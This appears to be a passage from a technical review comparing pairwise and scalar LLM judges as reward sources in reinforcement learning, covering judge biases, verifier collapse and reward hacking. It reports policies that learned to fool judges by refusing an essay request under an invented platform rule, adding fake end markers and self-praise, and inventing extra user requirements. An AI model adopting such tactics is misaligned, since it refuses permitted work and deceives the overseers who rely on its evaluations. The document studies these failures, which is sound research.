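Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that the better method depends on the kind of pair. They used ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and misleading pairs from LLMBar, in which one answer looks polished but doesn't do what the user asked. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which four OpenAI models agreed with the human label.

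| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scored separately | Ordinary pairs, compared | Misleading pairs, scored separately | Misleading pairs, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 |

Comparison did better than scoring on all the ordinary pairs and worse on all the misleading ones. Its lead on ordinary pairs may be overstated, because Jeong and colleagues used plain scores there, which often tie, but finer probability-weighted scores on the misleading pairs. On misleading pairs, comparison trailed by 16 points with the weakest judge and 2 with the strongest, so a more capable judge may lose little by comparing.

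Jeong and colleagues explain the pattern with a job interview. If two candidates for an engineering post speak equally well, the interviewer can ignore fluency and compare their technical skills. If one speaks much better, fluency may decide the matter. A simple formula for the judge's log-odds of preferring response 1 expresses the same idea:

$$\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2)}{1-P(y_1 \succ y_2)} = a\,(q_1-q_2) + b\,(s_1-s_2)$$

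Here $q$ is the quality that matters, $s$ is a superficial feature such as an assertive tone, and $a$ and $b$ are the weights the judge gives them. If both responses are equally assertive, the second term is zero however large $b$ is, and the Seed team's claim holds. But if only the worse response is assertive and the better one leads by 1 in quality, then with $a = 1$ and $b = 1.5$ the worse response wins with a probability of 0.62.

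The difference between two scalar scores has the same form, so shared features can cancel there too. Reading the responses together can change the weights, and both studies suggest that it often raises $b$ relative to $a$. This can happen even in models trained specifically as judges. Prometheus-v2-7b, for example, was right on 48.9% of Jeong and colleagues' misleading pairs when it scored the answers separately, but on only 39.2% when it compared them. Training on human comparisons, as Xu and colleagues did for Pairwise-RL, might still lower $b$. In *Writing-Zero*, the policy trained with a pairwise judge used less self-explanation as padding than the one trained with a scalar model.

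During reinforcement learning, responses from one policy share many traits, and these cancel out when the judge compares the responses with each other, but traits that vary between responses can still affect the result. If the judge keeps preferring assertive responses, the policy becomes more assertive until all its responses sound alike. Assertiveness then stops affecting the comparisons, but nothing pushes the policy back to its earlier tone.

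With a fixed reference, a superficial feature can also take up most of the available reward, leaving little for better writing. If an assertive tone adds 3 to the log-odds against a plainer reference, a response of equal quality has a win probability of 0.953. Improving the writing enough to add another 0.5 to the log-odds then raises the reward by only 0.018, compared with 0.122 if the tone had no effect.

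Asking the judge to reason first didn't reliably help. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that ended in a wrong verdict and found that 64 correctly described the weaker answer's flaws. StepFun's MetaRM targets the reverse error, in which a right verdict rests on flawed reasoning.

A more successful remedy was to have the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing them. On misleading pairs, this raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 68.0% to 78.1%, but GPT-4o's only from 85.9% to 86.2%. On ordinary pairs, it lowered accuracy by about 3 points for both GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.

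### Policies that learn to persuade the judge

A policy can discover misleading features by itself if they earn a reward. Tripathi and colleagues tested one such feature by making the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on MT-Bench more assertive. Those models rose sharply in a ranking based on pairwise verdicts but moved much less in one based on individual scores.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied policies trained against such judges. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight reasoning model, in place of human judgement. They trained smaller judges, built from Qwen3 models, on its scores, then used those judges to supply the rewards for three policies. The large model then scored the policies on 1,000 new prompts. If a policy learned to exploit only its own judge, that judge's scores would rise while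 the large model's scores fell.

This happened with judges that gave a score from 0 to 9 without reasoning. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score from their own judge, but the large model rated them lower and lower. Increasing the judge's size to 14 billion parameters delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it either. By contrast, *RewardDance* (2025) reports that scaling generative reward models up to 26 billion parameters reduced reward hacking in image generation.

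Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem. They were trained on the large model's written reasoning as well as its scores. Policies trained against these judges also earned rising scores from the large model, and those scores rose especially fast after about 700 to 1,000 training steps.

When asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B refused and claimed that a platform rule forbade it to write essays. It then added a fake end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal, and the text of an invented rule that banned exactly this request. Liu, Yu and colleagues inspected more than 100 responses and found the same strategy throughout.

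The strategy also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of ArenaHard 2.0, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time, which put it just ahead of DeepSeek R1, at 89.2%. The policy refused to write at all, so it had learned to persuade judges rather than to write better. The policies based on the other two models scored much lower here, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

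The team repeated the experiment with a reasoning pairwise judge, which agreed with the large model on 94.8% of test pairs. Each response's reward was the share of the other responses in its group that it beat. The resulting policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both.

This policy also used false end markers and praised its own work, but one of its tactics was specific to comparison. It added new requirements to the user's request and then met them in its own response. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's real requirements and marked the other response down for missing them, even though only the policy's response could have met them.

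The policy trained with individual scores reached only 39.1% on hard prompts, so pairwise training may have taught a more widely effective deception. However, the pairwise judge also had 8 billion parameters instead of 4 billion. Training with it took about six times as long, and the team didn't run larger pairwise experiments.

None of these failures required an outlier score. The individual scores lay between 0 and 9, the pairwise rewards lay between 0 and 1, and GRPO normalised both. A judge's agreement with the large model on a fixed test set also didn't reliably predict how well it would train a policy. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning had an agreement score of 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had 85.9, but only the reasoning judge trained a policy that the large model rated highly.

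Reasoning judges that hadn't learned from the large model's reasoning led to ordinary reward hacking. The other judges may have picked up the large model's blind spots along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to fool them could also fool the large model. Checking a policy with a more capable judge may therefore miss the problem if the training judge learned from that same judge. The team also rewrote the large model's instructions to warn about this kind of response, but the model still failed to detect it.

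### Expert writing that judges undervalue

Judges can also favour the wrong text when nobody has trained a policy to deceive them. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) took high-quality academic papers, removed a section from each, and had a language model write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol served as both writers and judges. The judges saw both versions in both orders and preferred the model's version to the expert's in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

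The judges showed this bias without comparison too. When they scored the versions against a rubric that GPT-5.6 had written for each section, the model's version won every time. The rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should contain, so sections that restated the whole paper gained points and human authors lost points for details they had left out on purpose. A judge of summaries could make the same mistake by rewarding coverage over good selection.

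Li, Jin and colleagues corrected the rubrics by repeatedly revising the instructions for writing them, using examples of expert and model writing. On five validation papers, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for the human sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for the model's. The new rubrics gave more credit for economy and careful selection.

This test was small and assumed that the published section was better. The revisions also aimed to widen the gap between human and model writing, so the rubrics could have ended up detecting human authorship. The team told the model that revised the instructions to rely on real differences in quality, not superficial signs, but it may not have done so.

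*LitReview Arena* (2026) offers some support from a related task, in which human experts and an automated judge both assessed literature reviews. The experts ranked human-written reviews first, but for overall usefulness the judge gave those reviews an Elo rating of 310 and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. On the standard Elo scale, this gap means the judge would almost never prefer the human-written review. The judge agreed more with the experts on coverage of the literature, where their scores had a correlation of 0.55.

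Limiting the reward to between 0 and 1 can't reveal this bias. Suppose experts prefer the model's section to the human one 30% of the time, but the judge adds 2 to the model's log-odds of winning because its prose is fluent. The model's win probability then rises from 0.30 to 0.76. Neither value would be an outlier in a histogram of rewards. Training could also be steady, because a consistent bias pushes the policy in the same direction at every step. Finding the error requires judgements from outside the system, such as expert labels.

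The bias also affects the choice of reference. Xu and colleagues thought human-written references would be ideal if they were easier to collect. With a judge like this one, a policy that experts rate below the reference would start with a reward of 0.76 and seem to have little room to improve. Comparing the policy's responses only with each other avoids this inflated starting reward, but it may hide the bias completely, because if none of the responses is as selective as an expert's, the judge never compares expert writing with fluent padding.

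### Middling scores and tiny gaps

A judge that gives nearly every response the same middling score has the opposite of an outlier problem. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, describe this failure in a model that they trained both to write programs and to judge pairs of its own programs. As verifier, the model gave each program a score $v$ between 0 and 1, and tests showed whether the program was correct ($y=1$) or not ($y=0$). They report that the verifier learned to answer 0.5 every time, because this was never very wrong. Their correction rewards only scores within 0.2 of the right answer:

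$$r = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\in\{A,B\}} \mathbf{1}\big(|v_i-y_i|\le 0.2\big)\,\big(1-|v_i-y_i|\big)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a score of 0.5 now earns nothing.

The paper's explanation of the collapse is incomplete. Without the threshold, a verifier that gives a program a 70% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.7 if it answers 1 and only 0.5 if it answers 0.5. A middling score matches the alternatives only when the verifier puts the chance at 50%. The collapse may therefore begin early in training, when the verifier can't yet distinguish good programs from bad ones and the reward favors no other score. The main text includes no training curve or run without the threshold that would settle this.

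The threshold also makes a verifier's scores less informative about its confidence, since a verifier that is 55% confident now does best to answer 1. This is acceptable for programs, which either pass the tests or don't, but stories have no such correct answer. If 55% of readers prefer one story to another, a win probability of 0.55 is correct, and the threshold would penalise it. A developer also can't tell from the scores alone whether a writing judge has collapsed or the stories are equally good. Testing the judge on pairs about which readers strongly agree would help.

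Joint training also failed when the policy wrote empty programs because the verifier could easily earn reward by marking them as wrong. Singh and colleagues prevented this by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program.

A policy trained with PPO learns very little from a judge whose scores are always about 0.5, because the advantages are close to zero, but a policy trained with GRPO may learn from noise. Under GRPO, four responses with rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 get advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as with rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1.

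*Pref-GRPO* uses this effect to argue for comparison. When individual scores are close together, the size of the policy update is proportional to $1/\sigma_r$, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the scores in the group. A small flaw in the scorer can then dominate training. One scorer gradually made the policy's images unnaturally dark, and another made them oversaturated. Shrinking the advantages would slow this drift without changing its direction, so the method replaces the scores with each image's share of pairwise wins.

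On the paper's own benchmark of how well images match their prompts, the untrained model scored 61.3. Training with the better individual scorer raised this to 63.6, and training with win rates raised it to 69.5. The largest gains were in rendering text correctly and in prompts that need logical reasoning. But the pairwise judge was a different model from the individual scorers, so it may simply have judged better.

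Win rates don't stop the magnification either, because normalisation still gives the winner a large advantage when the images are almost identical, as it does with the ranks in *ArenaFlow*. If the judge decided close cases at random, its choices would largely cancel out over many prompts, but a judge that consistently favours the darker image would still train the policy to make dark images. The pairwise judges in the study by Tripathi and colleagues rarely declared a tie between equally good answers and tended to favour particular styles, which suggests that close verdicts are often biased rather than random.

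*V1* gives better evidence that comparison can reveal real differences that individual scores miss. In one example, a model scoring 16 programs separately gave 12 of them 10 out of 10 and chose one that was too slow to pass the tests. When it compared the programs in pairs, it chose a faster, correct one. Equal scores had kept the judges from being distracted in the formatting test, where the answers were equally good, but here they didn't distinguish the correct program from the slow one. With 64 model calls for writing and judging combined, Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached about 45% accuracy on programming benchmarks by comparing programs and about 33% by scoring them separately.

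Developers can also avoid magnifying small gaps without a pairwise judge. Singh and colleagues subtract the group's mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation, so a gap of 0.01 between two rewards stays 0.01 between their advantages. In mixed training, however, leaving out the division would bring back the difference in scale between a scalar reward model and a verifier.
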